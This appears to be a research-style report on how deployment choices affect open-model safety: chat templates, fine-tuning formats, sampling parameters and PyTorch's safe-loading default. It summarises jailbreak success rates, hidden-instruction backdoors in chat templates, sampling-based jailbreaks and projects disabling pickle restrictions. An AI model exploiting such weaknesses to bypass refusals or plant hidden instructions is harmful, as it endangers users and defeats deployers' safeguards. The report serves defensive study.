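If a model's refusal is determined at the template markers, an attack that disguises the request there can succeed even if the answer becomes obviously harmful. Leong and colleagues therefore also checked the answer as the model generated it. They found that a classifier from the template region could recognise harmful content at this stage too, and when it did, they adjusted the model's internal values to trigger a refusal.

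They tested this against three known attack methods. With Gemma 2 9B, the share of requests on which each attack succeeded fell from 89.3% to 0%, from 62.3% to 5.7% and from 94.3% to 11.9%. One of the attacks had never worked on Llama 3 8B. The success rates of the other two fell from 29.6% to 3.1% and from 56.6% to 16.2%.

These are large improvements for a method that needs no retraining. However, refusals still depend on the chat template, and the researchers present the method as a proof of concept. A deployer would have to modify the software that runs the model and know how often the check interrupts harmless answers. The frequency of those interruptions can decide whether people keep a protection, as it did with Meta's system prompt for Llama 2.

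### Fine-tuning and the safety prompt

Many companies fine-tune an open model before they use it. The pharmacy chain might train its assistant on several thousand past conversations with customers. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Lyu and colleagues investigated whether the format affects how much refusals weaken.

In their main experiment, they trained the Llama 2 model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems that has no connection with safety. They varied the format both in training and in use. The "plain" format had only the instruction markers. The "safety prompt" format added Meta's original system prompt. The "Alpaca" format put the markers around a stock introduction from Alpaca, an early set of training examples. The results for fine-tuned models are averages of three training runs:

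| Format in fine-tuning | Format in use | Maths problems solved | Harmful answers (DirectHarm4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Plain | 20.3% | 2.75% |
| None (original model) | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca | Alpaca | 33.1% | 46.4% |
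| Alpaca | Safety prompt | 21.8% | 1.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model better at maths, but it also made the model less safe when the company kept the same format afterwards, whichever format that was. The model that had the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and use gave more harmful answers than the one that never had it. The best result came from fine-tuning in the plain format and adding the safety prompt only when the model was in use. Compared with having the prompt in both stages, this cut harmful answers from 18.1% to 1.1% and lowered maths scores by 3.5 percentage points.

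Lyu and colleagues call this strategy "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to comply with any request in the training format. If that format included the safety prompt, the model would learn to comply even when the prompt is present. Leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning would preserve the caution that the model learned to associate with it during its original safety training. The researchers say they don't understand the mechanism well.

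The paper describes the strategy as keeping most of the improvement in maths, but this overstates the result for the Alpaca format. The model fine-tuned in that format solved 21.8% of the problems with the safety prompt, compared with 6.5% for the original model with the same prompt. But the original model had already solved 20.6% in the Alpaca format, so a company in this position would have gained only 1.2 percentage points from fine-tuning.

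The pattern was similar with safety prompts besides Meta's, including the default one for another company's MPT models. The researchers also tried a method that puts safety reminders both before and after the user's request. It reduced harmful answers to 0.2% when the model had been fine-tuned without the reminders, but the rate was 21.5% when the training data included them too. Fine-tuning with one safety prompt and then switching to another did not reliably restore safety.

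### Results with other data and models

The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenOrca, a large general collection of questions and answers, and ChatDoctor, a collection of medical conversations. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The table gives the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm4:

| Model and training data | Original model, safety prompt | Plain in both stages | Safety prompt in both stages | Plain, then safety prompt |
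|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 0% | 11.0% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 36.3% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 3.05% | 3.75% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 4.5% |

Fine-tuning on OpenOrca did the most damage, but adding the safety prompt only after training did not reduce accuracy. With this strategy, the model answered 66.0% of an easier set of science questions correctly, compared with 65.7% with the plain format during both training and use, and 53.0% with the safety prompt during both. These figures come from a single training run.

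ChatDoctor is closest to the pharmacy's situation, and fine-tuning on it did little harm. The original model's rate in the plain format was 4.5%, so the fine-tuned model was slightly safer in that format. Adding the prompt only later had a small benefit. On AdvBench, an older test with 520 harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers was 1.71% with the prompt in both stages and 0.04% with the prompt added only later.

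For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the strategy greatly reduced harmful answers, but they were still six times as common as they had been with the safety prompt before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had improved the model's maths score by less than two percentage points, so a careful company might have decided against it. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern with a third model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, as with Llama 2.

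All three models date from 2023, so a company that fine-tunes a current model should repeat the comparison rather than rely on these percentages. The results also depend on the test. The Llama 2 model with the plain format in both stages gave harmful answers to 0.26% of the AdvBench requests but 11% of those in DirectHarm4, so testing with AdvBench alone would have made fine-tuning look harmless.

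### Could a company fix this another way?

The researchers tracked models during training and found that those with the same format in training and in use generally became more useful and more dangerous together. Stopping training earlier to preserve caution would therefore generally also make them less useful. Adding the safety prompt only in use gave a better balance of usefulness and safety throughout training.

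Another approach is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. The researchers added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the maths problems. Harmful answers on DirectHarm4 then fell from 11% to 0.25% with the plain format in both stages, and from 15.75% to 2.5% with the safety prompt in both. On this evidence, a company with good examples of refusals might not need to worry about the format.

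However, the added examples closely resembled the test requests, so the researchers wrote 100 harmful requests in a very different style. The original model had resisted almost all of them. When the safety prompt was present during both fine-tuning and use, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 38, or 12 if the training data included refusals. When the prompt was added only after fine-tuning, those numbers fell to 5 and 4. Refusal examples protect best against the kinds of request a company has thought of, so it makes sense to combine them with a safety prompt that is added only after fine-tuning.

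### Why the usual habit works against this advice

Programmers normally use one template for both training and deployment, and Hugging Face recommends applying a model's template to the training data. This makes sense for performance, because a model does best with text like its training data. Hugging Face's TRL library can also copy another model's template before fine-tuning (Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*).

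A developer can follow both this recommendation and the advice of Lyu and colleagues. In their best combination, the instruction markers stay the same in training and live use, and only the safety prompt changes. The pharmacy's engineer can format the training conversations with the model's own template, leave out the safety prompt, and add it as a system message when the assistant goes live.

But the engineer has to do this deliberately, because a template that inserts a stock system prompt adds it to the training data too. For a time, some copies of Llama 2's template included Meta's safety prompt. Anyone who used such a copy for both fine-tuning and deployment would have had the prompt in both stages, the combination that produced 18.1% harmful answers in the maths experiment. Using a template without a stock prompt leads to the plain format in both stages, which produced 11% harmful answers.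 The combination that produced 1.1% requires a change between training and deployment, so no single stored prompt can provide it by default.

### Templates inside GGUF files

A GGUF file, the kind that llama.cpp runs on personal computers, combines a model's weights with metadata, which can include a chat template and system instructions. Users download only one file, and the program finds the template inside it. Few people will ever read that template, because it is part of a binary file that may be several gigabytes, whereas an ordinary repository shows it as readable text on a web page.

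A converted file keeps the template it had when it was converted, even if the developer later corrects the original. A database kept by Palo Alto Networks lists several template corrections in Google's Gemma 4 repository, including some that changed how tool calls (requests from the model to use other software) are handled. Someone with an early conversion could still be using the faulty version.

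Converters and users also have good reasons to edit templates. Hugging Face warns that a template may fail outside Python if it relies on Python-specific features, and many deployment programs use other languages. In *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a developer blames Alibaba's official templates for crashes and broken agents in local use, and offers replacements. People who install such a replacement to get a working model also accept a stranger's version of the text that surrounds every request.

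A harmful edit to a chat template could add an instruction that the user never sees. Such an edit affects only the model's answers, unlike a model file that runs code as it loads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, a 2026 conference paper, showed that altered templates can change a model's behaviour and still pass the Hub's automated security scans.

### The Splunk audit

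To find out whether anyone was already doing this, Hodgkinson collected templates from GGUF files across the Hugging Face Hub in *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk. In January 2026, the Hub listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts.

Because downloading all of these files in full would have been impractical, Hodgkinson wrote a scanner that fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the metadata is, and extracted every chat template field. Rewriting the scanner from Python to Rust cut the time per repository from as much as two minutes to about ten seconds. Splunk's software then removed duplicates, reducing the metadata from roughly 156,000 files to about 1,200 distinct entries and finally to around 50 unique templates, few enough for a person to read.

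Nearly all the models had a template, and Hodgkinson found none that looked malicious. The main template field had 24 different values, mostly because people had added their own templates to existing ones or copied examples from documentation. Another field, for tool-use instructions, had five values, all harmless. One well-known group of converters had filled in a field that sets the beginning of a response, and this also looked normal.

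Hodgkinson also compared the template inside each file with the one visitors see in the repository, because a hidden instruction would make the two differ. The differences concerned style and structure or came from adapting the model to other software. Hodgkinson concluded that poisoned templates in GGUF files are a plausible risk that nobody appears to be exploiting yet.

This evidence is reassuring because the audit covered a large part of the public supply, but it describes the templates in a single month. Hodgkinson analysed far fewer files than the Hub holds, so some variants of a model may not have been inspected. Hodgkinson also relied on personal judgement to assess each template, and expects a real attack to be subtle, perhaps an instruction that looks like good practice. Because Hodgkinson looked for malice rather than mistakes, the audit can't show how many templates matched the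 format in which the model had learned to refuse.

### Checking a template before using it

Hodgkinson advises anyone who converts, hosts or uses GGUF models to inspect their templates, index them and compare them over time. Because there are few unique templates, a company that keeps a list of those it has approved would only occasionally need to read a new one.

Comparing the embedded template with the one in the same repository is quick, but the uploader controls both and could change them together. The original developer's repository is a better reference. Somebody still has to read the differences, because some will be legitimate corrections.

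Operators of vLLM can also specify a template when they start the server. The pharmacy's engineer could save a copy of the developer's template, check it and use it for every deployment, whatever the downloaded repository contains. The engineer would then have to watch for the developer's corrections, because the saved copy would not update automatically.

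## Sampling parameters and vLLM's switch to the model's own settings

After the chat template formats a conversation, the sampling parameters affect which words the serving engine picks for the answer. A model that nearly always refuses a request may still answer it occasionally, and how often depends on these parameters. Their values may come from the application, the model's repository or the engine. In early 2025, vLLM changed which of these sources it used by default.

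### How the engine picks the next word

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Lowering the temperature widens the gap in probability between likely and unlikely tokens, and raising it narrows the gap. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so engines treat it as greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score.

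Suppose someone asks the pharmacy's assistant for help forging a prescription, and the model has only two possible first words. "I", which begins "I can't help with that", has a score of 4, and "Sure" has a score of 1. With these invented scores, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | "I" (refusal) | "Sure" (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
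| 2 | 81.8% | 18.2% |

The model is the same in every row, but "Sure" is about 74 times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at 0.5. If "Sure" has the higher score, raising the temperature makes it less likely. For a harmless question that the model normally answers, a higher temperature therefore makes a false refusal more likely. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, and a response that begins with "Sure" can still decline a sentence later.

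Two other parameters remove unlikely tokens before the engine draws one. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p or more, according to the documentation of OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models. Both are mainly meant to prevent nonsense, but they can also affect refusals. At a temperature of 1, "I" has more than 90% of the probability, so with a top-p of 0.9 the engine discards "Sure" and the assistant always starts with a refusal. At a temperature of 2, "I" has only 81.8%, so the same top-p keeps both words. A top-k of 1 leaves only "I" at any temperature.

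### A change that looked like a bug

A model's developer can recommend sampling parameters in the generation config, a small file in the model's repository. Early 2025 versions of vLLM ignored this file unless the programmer asked for it. According to a comment in vLLM's sample program *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, they did this to keep the engine's behaviour "consistent with the previous version". An application that set nothing got vLLM's own values, a temperature of 1 with top-k and top-p switched off.

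Pull request 12622 reversed the default, so that vLLM applied the file whenever a model had one. Some users discovered this only after upgrading. In March 2025, SorenNumind (2025), in *[Bug]: Temperature is ignored in vLLM 0.8.0/0.8.1* described sending a model ten random letters and digits at a temperature of 10. At that temperature the output should be gibberish, and in version 0.7 it was. In version 0.8 the model replied coherently that the message didn't seem to mean anything, and changing the temperature made no difference.

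The maintainers could not reproduce the problem with a Llama model or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they could with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also accepts images. They traced it to that model's generation config, which set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. The engine was applying the user's temperature, but these two values left only one token to sample from. The user had not set either value and had not needed to know about them before the upgrade.

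The maintainers closed the report a day after it arrived, calling the cause "a default behavior change" and apologising for the confusion. Starting the server with an option that restores vLLM's own values fixed the user's problem. Wang, in *[Misc][Doc] Add note regarding loading generation_config by default*, then added notes to the documentation and a warning that appears when a model's file overrides vLLM's values.

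The new default is sensible because a model's developer usually knows better than the engine's maintainers which values suit the model. According to vLLM's documentation, the file will give the best results in most cases. However, the notes and the warning came after the change, and a company that upgrades its servers automatically may have nobody reading the start-up messages.

The change also gave whoever uploads a model more control over how it behaves when others run it, as storing chat templates in model repositories had done. People edit generation configs for practical reasons. For example, chriswritescode proposed a change titled *Update generation_config.json* to stop a model from repeating itself endlessly in SGLang. An edit like this can alter how consistently a model refuses requests, even if nobody involved is thinking about refusals.

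### Which value takes precedence

Modular, which makes a serving engine called MAX, documents the order of precedence in *SamplingParamsGenerationConfigDefaults*. A value from the user comes first, then the model's generation config, then the engine's own default. MAX applies this order to each parameter separately, so if the pharmacy's application sets only the temperature, top-p still comes from the model's file. A vLLM server has worked the same way since the change.

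But vLLM behaves differently when a program uses it directly as a library rather than through a server. A maintainer explained to SorenNumind that vLLM uses the model's values if the program passes no sampling parameters, but that passing a set of parameters replaces all of the model's values, even for parameters the program didn't set. The sample program avoids this by loading the model's recommended values and then changing only the temperature.

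This could easily mislead a company that tests a model before deploying it. An engineer might run 1,000 harmful requests through the library at a temperature of 0.7, then set the same temperature on the server that customers use. The test would run with top-p switched off, but the server would use the top-p in the model's file, so the model would refuse at different rates in the test and on the server.

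Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, listed the values that different software applies when the user sets nothing. Each cell gives the temperature, top-p and top-k:

| Model | Transformers | Ollama | vLLM's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.6, 0.90, 50 | 0.8, 0.90, 40 | 1.0, 1.00, off |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0, 0.95, 64 | 1.0, 0.95, 64 | 1.0, 1.00, off |
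| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7, 0.80, 20 | 0.8, 0.90, 40 | 1.0, 1.00, off |

Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, uses the same sampling values as Transformers for Gemma but not for the other two models. The researchers tested vLLM 0.8.5 but read its values from the engine's own settings object, whereas a server running that version would have used the values in the model's file.

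In all three rows, vLLM's own values allow at least as much randomness as the values in Transformers, which come from the model's file. For models like these, the 2025 change would have reduced the randomness of output in applications that set no sampling parameters.

The same researchers measured how much the choice of software changed scores on tests of factual knowledge and social bias. They attribute about 39% of the variance in scores at default settings to the software itself, and the rest to random sampling and different defaults. Judging by their figures, the default limit on output length mattered much more than the other defaults. The variance was 0.00112 when every program had identical sampling parameters, 0.00118 when each used its own parameters but could write up to 256 tokens, and 0.00190 when the length limit also varied. By default, Transformers stopped after 20 tokens and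 vLLM after 16, while Ollama had no limit. The researchers didn't measure refusals, but a limit of 16 tokens could also cut off an answer before it reached the harmful part.

A user's explicit value usually takes precedence, but a hosted service may not apply it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes an attempt to vary the temperature of several models through online services. For all but two models, the answers were distributed the same way at 0 and at 2, and the paper concludes that the services were not applying the setting. Other hosts are more open about what they use. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) refers customers to the model's generation config, where the recommended values for Llama 3.3 70B are a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. If the file doesn't define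 a parameter, the company passes no value for it.

### How much refusals vary

Sampling parameters change the probability of a refusal, so a refusal rate describes a model together with its settings. Two recent studies measured how much the temperature and the random seed affect refusal rates. The seed is the number that starts the engine's random number generator, so different seeds normally produce different tokens.

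Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then classified all 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full answers. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the five seeds didn't all lead to the same classification:

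| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

In theory, the seed should make no difference at a temperature of 0. Larsen attributes the changes that still occurred to tiny rounding differences in the graphics card's calculations and to inconsistency in the classifier. For 154 requests, Qwen2.5 gave the same response all five times at this temperature, but Claude classified the identical responses inconsistently for nine of those requests. Classifier inconsistency therefore accounts for at least nine of the model's 81 changes at temperature 0.

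Many of the other changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Across all 20 responses, the classification changed for an average of 24.9% of requests. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

A higher temperature also didn't make the models more compliant overall. The share of full answers was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0%, though Larsen suspects that some of the responses had become less coherent. Larsen measured consistency as the share of responses to each request that received the most common classification. The average share fell from 0.977 at a temperature of 0 to 0.942 at 1.0, a small but statistically clear effect.

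The consistency of responses depended heavily on the type of request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same classification. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but a few sorting mistakes could not explain the gap. Responses seem to be least consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

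Larsen's results also give a rough idea of how vLLM's change affected refusals. The study used version 0.6.3 with top-p and top-k switched off, so its results at a temperature of 1.0 show how an old vLLM server behaved when an application set no sampling parameters. The other Llama files mentioned above recommend a temperature of 0.6. If the file for Llama 3.1 8B does too, the closest result in the table is for 0.7, where 17.2% of requests had inconsistent classifications, compared with 23.6% at 1.0. The change therefore probably made this model's refusals somewhat more consistent, and the top-p of 0.9 may have helped further.

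Howard, Su and colleagues (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026) tested seven models, including recent ones from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 families. They first recorded which of 2,650 prompts each model refused with greedy decoding. Then they sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and counted how many refusals remained. For six models they kept the developer's recommended top-k and top-p, so those models' results at 1.0 are closer to ordinary use than Larsen's.

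At a temperature of 1.0, the models still gave most of their refusals. Llama 3.1 8B kept between 98.5% and 99.7% of them, depending on the set of prompts, and Qwen2.5 7B kept between 94.2% and 96.8%. At 2.0, the average for all seven models was 91.9%, and the lowest result was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8 27B. None of the recommended temperatures in the table of engines is above 1.0, so a deployer who keeps the defaults should see only a small effect on refusals.

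At a temperature of 2.0, Llama 3.1 wrote almost nothing but gibberish with its recommended top-p, so Howard and colleagues used a different method of removing unlikely tokens for it. A panel of three classifiers judged the responses. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 examples, and in the other five it wrongly counted the response as a refusal.

Small percentages add up when a model receives the same request many times. At a temperature of 1.0, Qwen2.5 failed to repeat about 5.5% of its refusals in any one attempt. If every prompt had been equally likely to fail, about 43% of them would have failed at least once in ten attempts:

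1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

Only 17% of the prompts led to a coherent answer rather than a refusal in any of the ten attempts. The failures were concentrated on a minority of prompts, which fits Larsen's finding that borderline requests are the least stable. For Llama 3.1, the share was 3%. At 2.0, it ranged from 14.5% to 38.2% across the seven models.

### Testing under the settings that customers get

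Greedy decoding is attractive for safety tests because its results are easy to repeat. In Larsen's study, a single greedy response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five responses 98.7% of the time. At a temperature of 1.0, this fell to 90.3%, and taking the majority of three responses raised it only to 94.8%. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the responses being checked were among the five that determined the majority.

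A greedy test is repeatable, but if the pharmacy's server runs at a temperature of 1.0, the test will miss a harmful answer that appears there once in 20 attempts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that most tests of how well models resist misuse use greedy decoding, and that this makes the models look safer than they are in realistic use.

Rare failures are hard to find even with the right settings. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), many safety tests sample only one response per prompt, and even several hundred are probably too few to estimate how often a model misbehaves. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 300 attempts has a 97% chance of missing it. A service that receives 100,000 such prompts a month would produce about ten harmful answers.

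*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, switched off the generation configs of its open-weight models before varying the temperature in vLLM. This isolates the effect of temperature, which a low top-k or top-p can hide, as SorenNumind found. A company that wants to know how its product will behave should instead test with every setting the product uses.

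### Making refusals hold under other settings

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, found that models that looked safe at their default settings did much worse under other ordinary settings. The small effects in the later studies are consistent with this, because attack researchers look for the worst case, while Larsen and Howard and colleagues mostly measured average effects.

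Huang and colleagues proposed safety training that covers a variety of ways of generating text, rather than just one, so that the model learns to refuse under all of them. They report that this reduces the problem to a reasonable extent, and they want developers to test models more thoroughly before release. As with filtered training data, the protection becomes part of the weights. But only someone able to retrain the model can add it, so the pharmacy's engineer would normally have to rely on the developer.

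*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a method for training models to decide whether a request is safe before they start reasoning about it. The trained models still gave more harmful answers when sampling was more random, and temperature had a larger effect than top-k or top-p.

Howard and colleagues' solution changes the serving software without changing the model's weights. The engine first generates the start of a response with greedy decoding and compares it with a list of common refusal openings. If it matches one, the engine completes the greedy refusal and returns it. Otherwise, the engine discards this text and samples a response at the normal temperature. For most harmless requests, the engine can rule out a match after a few tokens, so the check added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response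 time for requests that the models didn't refuse.

At a temperature of 2.0, the check raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. It would suit a creative-writing service that needs a high temperature for variety. But it also preserves false refusals, and it does not block harmful requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

A lower temperature is a simpler option, and Larsen recommends it where safety is critical. The pharmacy would lose little, because it needs accurate answers more than varied ones. But a lower temperature only makes the model give its most likely response more often. If that response answers a dangerous question, greedy decoding will give it to nearly every customer who asks.

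### Do developers state their settings?

Most published results don't include enough information to tell which settings produced them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, test and measure. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the groups and the maximum response length from 95.6%.

Developers documented their tests less completely than outsiders did. For 180 combinations of model and test, the researchers had results from both the developer and somebody else. On average, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers 0.0%. These figures cover all kinds of tests, with no separate count for safety. They also come from structured databases, so a developer who mentioned the temperature only in a long technical report may appear to have omitted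 it. *Position* (2026), a paper about fairness testing, likewise says model cards rarely include information on sampling settings and variation between seeds.

Academic studies of refusals can be much more precise. Larsen lists the engine and its version, the temperatures, seeds, top-p, top-k and length limit, and notes that the Claude classifier ran at its default temperature of 1.0. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to questions about biology, reports a temperature of 0.7 and five attempts per prompt. It acknowledges the single temperature as a limitation and warns that five attempts can't show how models that seldom refuse behave in rare cases.

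Masoudian and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the engine, its version and every generation setting. The version matters because default settings can change between releases. A developer who tested Llama 3.2 1B without changing any settings would have used a temperature of 1.0 on a vLLM 0.7 server and 0.6 on a vLLM 0.8 server, and could have reported "default settings" for both tests.

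## PyTorch's change to how model files are loaded

In January 2025, PyTorch, the library that does the underlying calculations for most open models, changed a default that affects the security of computers loading model files. Before then, opening a file with torch.load, PyTorch's standard loading function, could run any code that the file's creator had put in it. By default, the function now accepts only tensors (the grids of numbers that hold a model's weights) and a short list of other types.

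### Why opening a pickle file can run code

PyTorch normally saves models with pickle, Python's general format for saved objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows in order as it opens the file. For this reason, *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of the software that reads such files, calls a pickled object a "pickle program".

Suppose the pharmacy's software saves the date of an appointment, 5 December 2026. To rebuild the date, Python finds the date type in its standard library, puts the numbers 2026, 12 and 5 on a stack (a pile of intermediate results) and calls the date type with those numbers. The finished date replaces them on the stack. After the last instruction, Python returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded object.

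The instructions that find and call the date type can also find and call almost any other function that Python can reach, including functions that delete files or start other programs. Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding an object. This freedom also makes pickle convenient, because programmers who create a new type can specify which function should rebuild it, so the format can store nearly anything. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about the danger back to 2011.

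The code runs while the file is being opened, so checking the loaded object afterwards is too late to stop it. It has the same access as the program that opened the file, which on the pharmacy's server might include customers' records and the passwords for other systems.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, files saved since version 1.6 are normally ZIP archives that keep the model's numbers in separate entries, alongside one pickle that describes how they fit together. The numbers are harmless and make up most of the file, but the pickle is a program that can do damage even if it is only a small part of a file of several gigabytes.

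### How weights_only restricts the instructions

The weights_only option replaces Python's pickle reader with a stricter one that PyTorch's developers wrote. The stricter reader cannot import anything from elsewhere in Python while it opens a file. If an instruction in the file names a type or function that isn't on a list of permitted ones, the reader stops with an error.

PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, the change that introduced the option, started with a short list of permitted types. The list included basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with PyTorch's own types for tensors and their storage.

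This is enough for a model saved the way PyTorch recommends, as a "state dict", a dictionary that gives every tensor a name. But the strict reader would reject the pharmacy's appointment, because the date type isn't on the list. Programmers can add types they trust, either for a whole program or for one part of it.

Scanners usually check uploaded models against a list of forbidden functions, and whoever compiles that list has to think of every dangerous function in advance. A list of permitted types blocks anything not on it, including dangerous functions that nobody thought of, but it also rejects many harmless files.

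### From option to default

Kellas and colleagues date the restricted loading option to PyTorch 1.13, in November 2022. It was off by default, so existing programs kept working but still ran any code a file contained. The developers also added a setting that forced restricted loading throughout a program. A cautious company could use this setting to protect itself even if it relied on other people's code that it couldn't easily edit.

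Starting with version 2.4, PyTorch displayed a warning that the default would change. The developers changed it in November 2024 in the nightly builds, which are test versions of the latest code. The change reached the general release, version 2.6, on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*, a newsletter about the project. By then, programmers who did not know about the option had gone more than two years without its protection.

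In the announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki called the old default "inherently unsafe" because pickle can import and execute arbitrary functions. The developer cited a recent incident at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. According to the announcement, an intern had attacked model training on a large computer cluster, partly by inserting malicious code into checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training so that it can resume later.

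This example weakens the usual advice to open only files from trusted people, since a company would normally trust its own checkpoints. But a restricted loader offers limited protection against an insider, who may also be able to edit the program that opens the file. mikaylagawarecki expected the change only to "incrementally improve" safety.

The maintainers knew the change would break some programs. State dicts with ordinary tensors would load as before, but files that held a whole model as a Python object would fail. mikaylagawarecki told people using such files to turn the restriction off, while noting that saving models this way had never been good practice. Files with special kinds of tensor, or with arrays from the numerical library NumPy, would load only after the programmer permitted the types involved. The announcement also pointed to TorchFix, a tool that finds every place where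 a program loads a file without specifying the option.

PyTorch's release post called the new default "an important security improvement measure" and labelled it a compatibility-breaking change. Programmers had more notice of it than vLLM's users had of the change to sampling parameters. Warnings had appeared in two major versions, and anyone who missed them got an error rather than a silent change in behaviour.

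### Two ways past the error message

When PyTorch's strict reader rejects a file, the error message lists two solutions. The programmer can turn the restriction off, which "will likely succeed" but may let the file run code, or keep the restriction and permit the particular type that caused the error. The message includes a warning to do either only if the programmer trusts the source of what they are allowing.

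The message describes the danger accurately, but it lists the less safe solution first. That solution is also easier, because it takes one small edit and works immediately, while permitting types may take several attempts. PyTorch provides a function that lists the unpermitted types in a file, but it can miss types that appear only during loading, including some of NumPy's number types. The name that a programmer has to permit for these types also differs between versions of NumPy.

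A user in the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model* had permitted one NumPy function and kept the restriction on, but PyTorch still failed to load the file. At that point, a programmer with a deadline has a strong reason to turn the restriction off, even if the file needs only one more permitted type.

### Projects that restored the old behaviour

Many of the published responses did this. After PyTorch refused to load a file for Bark, Suno's text-to-speech model, because of a single NumPy type, ahmetozer27 proposed turning the restriction off in *Fix torch checkpoint loading*. The error message pasted into the proposal named the type and explained how to permit it. In *_pickle.UnpicklingError when loading .pth weights on PyTorch 2.6+*, LonleyViper reported that the same type had blocked an older file for EdgeYOLO, an object-detection program.

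This NumPy type represents a single number. It probably got into the files because somebody saved a statistic, such as a training score, alongside the weights. The restriction therefore blocked the files for a trivial reason, and the proposed fix for Bark removed the protection against every other function too.

Different copies of Coqui TTS, another speech program, have taken both approaches. coqui-ai's *Merge pull request #77 from shavit/71-torch-load* made the program load weights only. In another copy, gimdonghui (2025) turned that restriction off in March 2025 in *Fix*, citing compatibility with PyTorch 2.6. People who install what seems to be the same program may therefore have different protection, depending on the copy they use.

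Sometimes people other than a program's developers restored the old behaviour. Volunteers who package software for Nix, a system for installing programs, found that torchsnapshot, a library for saving checkpoints, no longer worked. Their change, *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*, edits the library's code during installation to turn the restriction off. A security reviewer who read only the original project's code would not find this edit.

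The risk also depends on where the files come from. If a program always loads the same official file, its users are at risk mainly if the official source is compromised. A voice-conversion project made the same edit in *Pytorch>=2.6 fix*, but its code loads whichever voice model the user selects. If users exchange such models with strangers, this is when they most need the restriction.

Kellas and colleagues give a similar example from flair, a library for analysing text. Its maintainers turned the restriction off in its loading function because flair's models need types that PyTorch doesn't permit. One of these models had more than a million downloads. Its users call flair and may never see torch.load, so most of them have no way of knowing that the restriction is off.

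### The FastSAM repair

FastSAM, a model that outlines objects in a picture, shows how hard it can be to find a good compromise. Its official file contains types from Ultralytics, an image recognition library, so PyTorch 2.6 won't load it by default. A bug report suggested turning the restriction off, on the grounds that the file was safe because it came from the official release.

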